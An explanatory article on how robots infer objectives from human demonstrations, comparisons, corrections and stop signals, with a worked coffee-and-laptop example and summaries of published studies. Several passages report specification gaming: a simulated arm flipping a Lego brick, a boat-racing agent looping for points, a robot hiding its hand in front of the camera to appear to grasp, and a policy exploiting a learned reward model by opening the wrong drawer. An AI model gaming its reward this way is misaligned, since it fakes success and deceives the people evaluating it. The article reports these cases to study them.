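# How robots learn what people want: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and knowing when to ask

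## Robot objectives and what human behaviour reveals about them

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers its objective from people's behaviour. Ordinarily, an engineer writes a rule for scoring what the robot does, and the robot searches for behaviour that scores well. In reward learning, the robot instead starts with a range of candidate rules and uses what people do as evidence about which is right. People may demonstrate the task, say which of two attempts they prefer, push the robot's arm while it is moving, or switch the robot off.

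The field grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Around 2011 Riad Akrour and others began to develop methods that learn from people's comparisons between behaviours, an approach now called preference-based reinforcement learning. Robot applications followed from the middle of the decade. Ashesh Jain and colleagues (2015) had robots learn from small improvements that users made to a planned motion, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) had the machine generate its own comparison questions, and Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) had a robot treat a push on its moving arm as information about what the person wanted. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational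 (implicit) choice*, then showed that one formula covers much of this work, some of it after small modifications.

### A cup of coffee and a laptop

A robot arm has to carry a cup of coffee across a table to a person on the far side, and a laptop lies in between. The arm can carry the cup straight over the laptop or take a longer detour around it. Versions of this scene recur in the research. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) use a coffee-carrying arm as their running example in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, and the experiments in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) add the laptop.

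A *trajectory* is one complete attempt at the task, recorded as the sequence of states the arm passes through and the actions it takes. For an arm, the state is the position and speed of every joint and an action is a set of torques, so a trajectory is a long list of numbers with much more detail than people care about. *Features* are measurable properties of a trajectory that people do care about, such as how close the cup comes to the laptop. This example uses two features. The laptop feature is 1 if the cup passes over the laptop and 0 otherwise. The length feature is 0 for the straight path and 1 for the detour.

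A *reward function* turns features into a score. For robot arms it is often a weighted sum: multiply each feature by a *weight* that expresses how much it matters, and add up the results. In symbols,

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ),

where ξ is the trajectory, Φ(ξ) the list of its features and θ the list of weights. Now take two people who might be sitting at the table. A careful user has a weight of −2 on the laptop feature and −1 on the length feature. A hurried user minds the extra length just as much but does not worry about the laptop (perhaps the cup has a lid), so the weights are 0 and −1.

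| Path | Laptop feature | Length feature | Careful user's score | Hurried user's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The detour is better for the careful user, and the straight path is better for the hurried one. A robot that knew the weights would only need to find the trajectory with the highest score and follow it. The arm that Losey and colleagues built works this way and replans whenever its estimate of the weights changes. Other robots learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action from what the robot observes at each moment. A policy's quality is the average score of the trajectories it produces. Both methods depend on the reward function, so if its weights are wrong, improving the optimiser only makes the robot better at the wrong task.

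### Where hand-written objectives go wrong

Suppose the engineer develops the arm on an empty table and writes a reward with a single feature, length, at a weight of −1. The arm works well until someone puts a laptop down. The straight path still scores 0 and the detour −1, so the arm carries hot coffee over the laptop every time. Leaving a feature out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, even though the engineer never judged laptops to be unimportant. The written rule now matches the wishes of the hurried user. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) warns of the same problem in cars, where a rule that rewards progress towards the destination but leaves out the passengers' experience may well produce hard acceleration and jerky motion.

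The missing feature also needs a suitable weight. If the laptop's weight is −0.5, the straight path scores −0.5 and the detour scores −1, so the arm still passes over the laptop. Only a weight below −1 changes its route. Such numbers are hard to judge by eye. If a delivered cup scores 1, a cup that stays where it is scores 0 and a ruined laptop scores −10, the penalty looks severe. But a robot that ruins a laptop on one attempt in eleven breaks even (ten deliveries at 1, one accident at −10), and at one in twelve, carrying coffee scores higher on average than leaving it alone.

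Knox and colleagues ran this kind of calculation on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers, picked ten for close study and could compute the scores for nine of those. First they compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Under seven of the nine reward functions the crash earned the higher score. Then they worked out how many kilometres per collision each rule demands before driving beats staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved of a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine belongs to a racing video game, to which real-world standards do not fairly apply.)

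Eight teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had chosen their weights by trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car on it, looked at the driving and adjusted the sum until the car behaved acceptably. Weights chosen this way suit the learning algorithm, training time and test roads used during tuning, but their effect under other conditions is unknown.

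One argument for mild collision penalties is that, under a realistic penalty, a learner that still drives badly may correctly learn that its best option is never to move, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a better policy, or gradually raise the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. They want designers to keep such leniency, which is a temporary training aid, separate from the definition of the task.

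An optimiser can also find behaviour that nobody intended. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. So the team added rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the stack. While they were working out these rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick over, because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down without lifting it. In another version, the arm never stacked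 the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

Krakovna and colleagues note that the rule also needed to require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Hardly anyone would think to write down those conditions beforehand, though anyone can see at a glance that an upturned brick is not a stack. Judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it, which is Krakovna and colleagues' main reason for learning rewards from people.

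Whether a flawed rule does harm also depends on the scene. The length-only rule, for example, does no damage on an empty table. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case of an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers think it would probably not have learned to do this on a track without the lagoon.

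### From a choice to a belief

To learn weights from behaviour, a robot needs a model of how a person with given weights would behave. The simplest model has people always pick the option with the highest reward. It breaks down at the first slip, because a single mistaken answer would rule out the true reward function for good. A softer assumption is therefore common, the *noisy-rational model*, in which people choose better options more often:

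P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)).

Here c is the option the person chose, r is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over all the options c′ the person had. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best option.

With two options, a and b, only the gap between their rewards matters:

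P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(a) − r(b)))).

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities, so choices can reveal differences in reward but not absolute levels. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) cap the overall size of the weights at 1 and mostly set β to 0.02 for demonstrations. On the coffee task, that β would describe a person who chooses almost at random. In their experiments, features can add up over a whole trajectory, so the same β can describe quite different behaviour.

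There are two reasons to use an exponential rather than another curve that rises with reward. Models of this shape have a long record in psychology and economics, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description, and the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε gives a smaller β. This makes the formula a sensible default, but it is not evidence that people choose this way, and they depart from it systematically.

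Bayes' rule then turns a choice into knowledge. The robot's *belief* gives each candidate reward function a probability, and after each choice the robot updates it:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Candidates under which the choice was likely gain probability, and the rest lose it.

Back at the table, the robot does not know whether it is serving the careful user or the hurried one, so it gives each a probability of 0.50. It shows both paths and asks which is better. The person says "detour". With β = 1 the careful user, for whom the detour is better by one point, gives this answer with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. The hurried user, for whom it is worse by one point, gives it with probability 0.27. Bayes' rule yields

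0.73 × 0.50 / (0.73 × 0.50 + 0.27 × 0.50) = 0.73

as the new belief in the careful user. With β = 3 the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and the same answer takes the belief to 0.95.

β sets how much each answer counts. In this example, every "detour" multiplies the odds on the careful user by e^β. Three such answers at β = 1 move the belief from 0.50 to 0.73, then 0.88, then 0.95. A single "detour" at β = 3 would also move it from 0.50 to 0.95. An answer of "straight" would cancel one "detour". No finite number of answers takes the belief to 1, so the robot can still recover from a person's mistakes.

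The robot's belief also determines what the arm should do. If the robot weights each possible user's score by that user's probability, the straight path is worth −1 at first (half of −2 plus half of 0), the same as the detour. After the user chooses "detour" once, at β = 1, the straight path falls to −1.46 while the detour stays at −1, so the arm should take the detour.

When β is very large, a choice rules out every reward function under which another option would have scored higher. If the two weights are the axes of a plane, the answer "detour" rules out the half of the plane where the laptop weight is greater than the length weight. Jeon and colleagues found that most methods for recovering a reward from comparisons start from this version of the update.

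### Feedback as a choice from a set

A comparison fits the formula easily because the person can see both options. Other kinds of feedback look less like choices. For example, a person who shoves a robot arm aside does not seem to be choosing from anything. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) sort feedback by what the person does. Guiding the arm through the whole task is a demonstration; pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of the motion is a correction; and watching and ranking its performance is a preference.

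Jeon and colleagues argue that all human feedback can be treated as an implicit choice. To interpret any piece of feedback, they say, a robot needs the set of options the person had and a way to translate each option into a trajectory, because a reward function can score only trajectories. They call this translation the grounding. The noisy-rational formula then applies unchanged.

| Feedback | What the person chooses from | What each option stands for | In the coffee task |
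|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory | The person guides the arm around the laptop |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | That trajectory | The person says "detour" |
| Correction | Every displacement the person could have given the arm at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position, with its endpoints in place | The person pushes the cup away from the laptop |
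| Stop | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | Off: the motion so far, then standing still. Nothing: the planned motion to its end | The person presses the button before the cup reaches the laptop |

Even a bare "off" can help the robot infer which user it is serving. Suppose either user loses 1.5 points if the cup never arrives. The arm sets out on the straight path, and the person stops it just short of the laptop. For the careful user, stopping the arm scores −1.5 and letting it continue scores −2. For the hurried user, the scores are −1.5 and 0. With β = 1, the careful user presses the button with probability 0.62 and the hurried user with probability 0.18, so the robot's probability that the user is careful rises from 0.5 to 0.77. The robot learns slightly more from the stop than it did from the answer to its question. Because it has learned about the user's weights, it can apply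 this information to later trips and other laptop positions.

A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, each calculated with its own β, provided that each piece of evidence depends on the person's reward function and not on the earlier pieces. A "detour" one day and a stop the next would together bring the robot's belief that the user is careful to 0.90.

The scheme is powerful because nobody has to display the options a person chose from. A person who demonstrates one good path has passed over thousands of others. But the robot has to guess what those others were, and it may guess wrong. Suppose the user guides the arm around the laptop because a lamp is blocking the straight path. The detour was then the only option, so either user would have taken it, and the robot's belief should stay at 0.50. A robot that overlooks the lamp and assumes both paths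 were open moves to 0.73, even though the demonstration gave it no evidence.

Jeon and colleagues extend this method to spoken instructions, praise and blame, and even the state of a room. If a carpet beside a paved path is still pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot has reason to do the same. A hand-written reward function can be interpreted in the same way. The engineer chose it over other possible rules because it produced good behaviour in the settings they were testing, so it is good evidence about those settings but weak evidence about others. From the length-only rule written for the empty table, the robot can therefore infer that short paths are good, but not how to treat laptops. This is one way to arrive at even odds between the careful user and the hurried one.

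### When a robot optimises what it has learned

An example with two features and two candidate users keeps the arithmetic simple, but many current systems learn a score directly from camera images. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) survey 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge a robot's behaviour against a description of its task, so that one model can serve many tasks. They also tested 27 such evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best ranked complete attempts well enough to be used for choosing and filtering them. However, their moment-to-moment scores followed how far the motion had advanced more closely than whether the task was getting done, and no evaluator gave a signal when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing.

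A robot can exploit a learned score in the same way as the Lego reward. Dharna and colleagues recount an early case in which a robot was trained to grasp objects using human comparisons of video clips. It instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The people judging the clips answered honestly, but they taught the robot to look successful.

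Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured the effect more carefully. They took a policy that could sometimes open the middle of several drawers and trained it further in simulation, using the published reward model Robometer to score its attempts. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the team instead trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The difference also appeared on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on task completion in 10.0%, and the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%.

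The explanation uses the same exponential as the noisy-rational model, but here the robot is the one choosing. If training penalises the new policy for straying from the old one, the best available policy multiplies the frequency of each old behaviour by the exponential of its reward. Behaviours that score higher than their competitors become more common, whether or not people want them. Robometer scored 0.85 at separating successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, largely because most failures were attempts that made no progress. It scored only 0.54 at distinguishing the right drawer from the wrong one. In the terms of the coffee task, the drawer's identity had a weight close to zero.

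Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without asking people for more labels. They re-rendered the images of each attempt with every object not named in the instruction back in its starting position, and used Robometer to score these images instead of the originals, so moving the wrong drawer no longer earned credit. With this reward, the Franka arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and the right one in 18.3%, against 17.5% for the unrepaired version.

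## Learning from demonstrations

A user can demonstrate the coffee task by guiding the arm by hand or by steering it with a remote control. The robot can use the recording in two ways. In *imitation learning*, it copies the person's actions by training a policy to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. The simplest version is behavioural cloning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot infers reward weights from the person's path and uses them to plan its own paths.

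The difference shows when the scene changes, for example when someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table. A cloned policy has learned to swing left halfway across, and unless the demonstrations included laptops in other places, it can't learn from them that the swing depends on the laptop. A robot that has learned a weight of −2 for passing over laptops can score every path in the new layout and take the best one. But it needs a list of features, a model of what its actions will do and the computing time to plan. Behavioural cloning needs none of these, which is a large part of its appeal.

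### Copying actions

Cloning can fail even when the scene stays the same. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the person visited. If one mistake didn't lead to others, a task of T steps would contain about Tε mistakes. But a mistake can take the arm somewhere the person never took it. The policy has no examples there, so it may get every later step wrong. Each of the T steps has a chance ε of starting a run of up to T mistakes, so the expected total can reach T²ε. For a policy that errs once in 1,000 steps, a 100-step task could then contain an average of up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that mistakes do grow this fast in some problems.

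More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues recorded a person driving in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, and trained a controller to copy the steering. Training on more laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The person's laps were very similar, so they included few examples of recovering from a mistake.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The robot trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and then runs it. The person looks at the situations the policy reached and labels each one with the action they would have taken. The robot adds these labels to all its earlier data, retrains and repeats. With about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds. A second test used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The cloned controller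 often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get away from one. DAgger's controllers reached those spots during training and learned to get unstuck.

DAgger guarantees that the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, with ε now measured on situations the robot itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a kart drifts towards the edge, the expert can soon steer it back to the middle, so u is small. When the expert cannot undo a mistake, such as spilling coffee on a keyboard, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain cloning.

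DAgger also requires a person to name the right action without controlling the robot. This is manageable with a one-axis joystick but much harder with a seven-joint arm. The person can instead take over the controls, and robots can train on those takeovers too.

Most of today's general-purpose robot models still start by copying demonstrations. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews 89 works on and around VLAs, the large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot actions. The model π0, from 2024, trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, or five years of full-time work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. People operating robots remotely collected most of these demonstrations. LingBot-VLA, from 2026, used about 20,000 hours, and its results improved steadily as its developers raised the amount from 3,000. π*0.6's developers report only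 "tens of thousands of hours". Many other teams count episodes instead of hours or give no figure, so any total for the field would be a guess.

Developers are now adding other sources of training data. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 was pretrained partly on 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands. π*0.6 also learns from its own attempts and from experts' interventions, using an estimate of how much better than expected each action turned out. On its hardest tasks, this more than doubled its rate of work and roughly halved its failures. Such methods still build on demonstrations.

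Most current VLAs that handle objects also reduce compounding errors by predicting a *chunk* of future actions at once. A policy that executes 16 actions per decision makes a sixteenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to start drifting. Chunking doesn't help with scenes missing from the data, though, and Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

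### Inferring the reward

The standard method for recovering weights from demonstrations comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They require the robot's model of the person to produce, on average, the same features as the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over trajectories meet that requirement. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is again the noisy-rational model, here with β absorbed into the weights:

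P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · Φ(ξ′)).

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have shown. The robot wants the weights that make the demonstration ξ_D most probable. Taking the logarithm gives

log P(ξ_D | θ) = θ · Φ(ξ_D) − log Z(θ).

To climb this function, the robot needs its slope with respect to θ. The slope of the first term is Φ(ξ_D), the features of the demonstration. The slope of log Z(θ) is

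(1 / Z(θ)) · Σ Φ(ξ′) exp(θ · Φ(ξ′)) = Σ P(ξ′ | θ) Φ(ξ′),

which is the average of the features over the paths that the current weights predict. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives the update, with a step size α:

θ ← θ + α · (demonstrated features − expected features).

If the person's path contains less of a feature than the robot expected, the robot lowers that feature's weight, and if it contains more, the robot raises it. The weights stop changing when the expected and demonstrated amounts match. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a robot that matches the person's average amount of each feature also matches their average reward, whatever the true weights are.

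On the coffee table, let both weights start at 0. The two paths then have a probability of 0.5 each, and the user demonstrates the detour. With α = 1, one step looks like this:

| | Laptop | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated features | 0 | 1 |
| Expected features | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Difference | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| New weights | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The detour now scores 0.5 and the straight path −0.5, so the robot expects the detour with probability 0.73. (If the user shows the detour every time, a small difference always remains and the weights keep growing. In practice, programmers penalise large weights or stop after a set number of steps.)

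For an arm or a road network, the sum over all trajectories is the hard part to compute. Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, which let them reuse calculations for stretches that several routes share. They applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the most probable route under the learned weights shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. For arms, which move through a continuous space, programmers usually estimate the sum from a sample of trajectories.

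### One demonstration, many rewards

The learned length weight is wrong. It is positive, as though the user enjoyed long journeys, while the careful user's true weight is −1. At this table, both sets of weights predict the same behaviour, because the detour leads by one point under each. The error would show if the laptop were removed, because the robot would still take the detour.

A second demonstration, on the empty table, fixes this. The user takes the short path. The robot had assigned the long one a probability of 0.62, so the length weight falls by 0.62 to −0.12. With the laptop back in place, the straight path scores −0.5 and the detour −0.12. The robot now correctly takes the detour when the laptop is there and the short path when the table is empty.

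The field has recognised this ambiguity from the start, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls it a key issue. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. More data from the same setting cannot remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that it persists even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. They also show that demonstrations from different environments can resolve it if the environments differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the importance of this condition with a reward under which experts in two environments both look almost optimal, yet a robot that follows it does very badly in a third.

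Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this lowers performance. They generated small artificial decision problems that shared one reward but differed in what each action led to. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, then tested it on 1,000 unseen problems. The table gives the worst shortfall from the best possible score, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

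| Method | Training settings differ evenly | Training settings differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one setting | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Inferred reward, one setting | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Imitation, varied settings | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| Inferred reward, each setting in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Inferred reward, learner picks the settings | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in a single setting transferred slightly worse than plain copying. A learned reward therefore carries over to new scenes only if the demonstrations come from varied scenes, and when the settings varied evenly, imitation gained almost as much from the variety. When they varied unevenly, the choice of setting made the largest difference. The learner in the last row asks for a demonstration in whichever setting it expects to teach it most about the weights. In a separate test with mazes, it often picked ones with no way to the goal, because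 an expert who cannot reach the goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares are all worth the same. These problems are tiny (20 states and five actions in the table's case) and the expert follows the assumed model exactly, so the figures are better evidence about the ambiguity than about real robot arms.

A robot can also act sensibly without resolving the ambiguity. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes methods that choose behaviour based on how well it does under several rewards consistent with people's input. This hedges against picking the wrong reward.

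### When people do not show what they want

People may want a robot to act differently from how they act themselves, which would break the assumption so far that their demonstrations show what they want, apart from some noise. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 people drive in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without their knowledge, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, and overall they chose significantly more defensive driving than they had demonstrated.

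Most of them thought they were choosing their own style. The style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with how they had driven. The study is limited because its participants were students, nearly all under 25, its simulator did not move, and the preference for caution was significant on only two of the four tasks. Still, a car that inferred these drivers' rewards perfectly would have driven many of them in a way they liked less than a more cautious style. No amount of data on their own driving would reveal this, because that data doesn't show how they want to be driven.

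In other cases people know what they want but can't show all of it at once. Someone guiding a robot arm with seven joints has to keep the cup upright, avoid collisions and stay clear of the laptop, all in one movement. If they concentrate on the cup, their distance from the laptop will vary from one attempt to the next, and the usual methods infer that this distance doesn't matter to them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead treat the variation as a reason for the robot to ask the person.

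Their method gives each feature its own rationality parameter, which is close to zero if the teacher neglected that feature. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, compares this with the variation from simulated teachers who did or did not attend to the feature, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then tells the teacher, "I am uncertain how to handle" the feature, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the flagged features and on the old ones for the rest.

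In simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more on request. Asking about the features the method had flagged recovered the reward better than asking about random ones, though how much better depended on which features the first ten demonstrations had ignored.

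Merker and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm. Everyone heard the four goals beforehand: keep the mug upright, keep it low, and stay away from electronics and from people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions: it asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the motion it currently rated best, or named the feature it was unsure about. The team added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured the change in the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is roughly the full range of possible scores. Naming the feature raised the quality by 0.021, while the other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

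That difference is statistically significant but small, and most of it came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the team weighted all demonstrations equally, the explained ones also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But that weighting is justified only with the explanation, because otherwise the robot cannot know what the teacher was attending to. The study also did not test the detection step on people, because the robot always named the right feature.

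The explanations did not make teaching feel easier, as participants reported similar workloads in all three conditions. Five preferred the explanation, five the robot's own attempt and two no guidance. Naming a feature could also cause misunderstanding. When told that the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop, some people moved the arm as far away as they could, while others showed a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before. In their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) no longer ask people to repeat a movement they have already found difficult. Instead, the robot produces two trajectories that differ in the neglected feature, and the person only has to choose between them.

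## Learning from comparisons between behaviours

Many people who could not steer a seven-jointed arm around a laptop can still say which of two attempts went better. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, point out that a remote control often has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm it drives, so even someone with a clear idea of the right motion may struggle to produce it. A person comparing two attempts also judges the robot's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. The drivers in Basu and colleagues' simulator wanted a more cautious car than their own driving suggested, and they could have shown that preference by picking the more cautious of two rides.

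However, each answer carries little information. A yes-or-no answer holds at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin toss, and less if one answer is more likely than the other. Human error reduces this further. In the coffee table example, if the careful and the hurried user are equally likely, one answer at β = 1 reduces the robot's uncertainty by only 0.16 bits, because either user gives the unexpected answer 27% of the time. At β = 3, the reduction is 0.72 bits. A demonstration that singles out one path from 1,024 equally likely ones could carry up to 10 bits.

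Questions with more possible answers raise the limit on how much a robot can learn from each one. Three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, so a full ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, slightly more than the 2.3 bits from picking the best of five. In Palan and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned as well from rankings of three trajectories as from picks out of five.

### The Bradley-Terry model

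Most systems that learn from comparisons use the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory a to trajectory b as

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the noisy-rational model with two options and β absorbed into the reward. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), the formula used for the robot's question to the careful and hurried users.

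To learn a reward, the robot looks for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable. It minimises the sum of −log P(preferred over rejected) over all answers. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one answer changes the weights by

θ ← θ + α · (1 − P) · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected)),

where P is the probability that the current weights gave to that answer. The rule is the same as the one for demonstrations (demonstrated minus expected features) when the person has only two paths to choose from. An answer that the robot already expected has P close to 1 and hardly moves the weights. A feature with the same value in both trajectories does not move its weight at all, so if neither path crosses the laptop, the answer teaches the robot nothing about laptops.

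People sometimes see no difference between two behaviours, so Bıyık and colleagues allow "about equal" as a third answer and add a number δ for the smallest gap a person notices. With δ = 1, the careful user, who prefers the detour by one point, answers "detour" with probability 0.50, "about equal" with probability 0.38 and "straight" with probability 0.12. In their simulations, this option reduced the number of wrong answers.

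### Three ways to represent the reward

The Bradley-Terry model works with any function that scores a trajectory. If that function is a weighted sum of features, the robot has only a few weights to learn and can learn them from few answers, but the function can represent only preferences for more or less of each feature.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) describes a task where modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features fails. A Fetch robot played a kind of mini-golf in which it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten users each gave eight targets different scores, and the robot knew neither the scores nor where the targets were. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed and angle, the best shot is always at an extreme of both, so the robot can never learn to aim for a target in the middle. A designer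 could add the distance to every target as a feature, but would need to know where the targets are.

They replaced the weighted sum with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions which assumes that similar trajectories have similar rewards. After an answer, the estimated reward rises around the preferred shot and falls around the rejected one. Far from any shot the person has judged, the estimate stays uncertain. Each method got 15 questions per user:

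| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions of new answers | Users' rating of the best shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Chosen by the robot | 62% | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Gaussian process | Chosen by the robot | 74% | 6.9 |

The accuracy figures come from only five test questions per user. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. Gaussian processes also become slow when there are many features, and someone still has to choose them.

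A neural network can score robot states or camera images directly, so it needs no feature list, but it has far more parameters to learn. Paul Christiano and colleagues made this approach widely known in 2017, when a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons of short clips. PEBBLE, which Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, learned more from each comparison. It first had the simulated robot explore without any reward, so that people had varied clips to compare from the start, and it rescored the robot's past experience whenever the learned reward changed.

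According to Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, neural rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. The backflip needed far fewer, but it was a single movement in simulation. Pretraining now brings the number down for real robots too. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, started from a vision-language model with four billion parameters and trained it to score camera recordings of four tasks, using between 239 and 325 pairs of attempts per task. (People judged each pair on several criteria, so the number of answers was larger.)

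### Demonstrate first, then compare

Demonstrations carry more information and comparisons are more accurate, so Palan and colleagues combined them in DemPref. The robot forms its first belief about the weights from the user's demonstration of the task. It then shows the user two trajectories, picked because it expects to learn a lot from the choice between them, and updates its belief with the answer. It repeats this step until it has learned enough. On the coffee table, one demonstrated detour would make the robot fairly confident that laptops matter. It could then ask about what the demonstration left open, such as how high to carry the cup.

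In simulation, adding one demonstration meant the robot needed far fewer questions. A robot that used only comparisons needed 30 questions in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a simulated Fetch arm to match the accuracy DemPref reached with one demonstration and ten questions. On the reaching task, however, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations on an arm. Several poor demonstrations can make the robot confident about the wrong weights.

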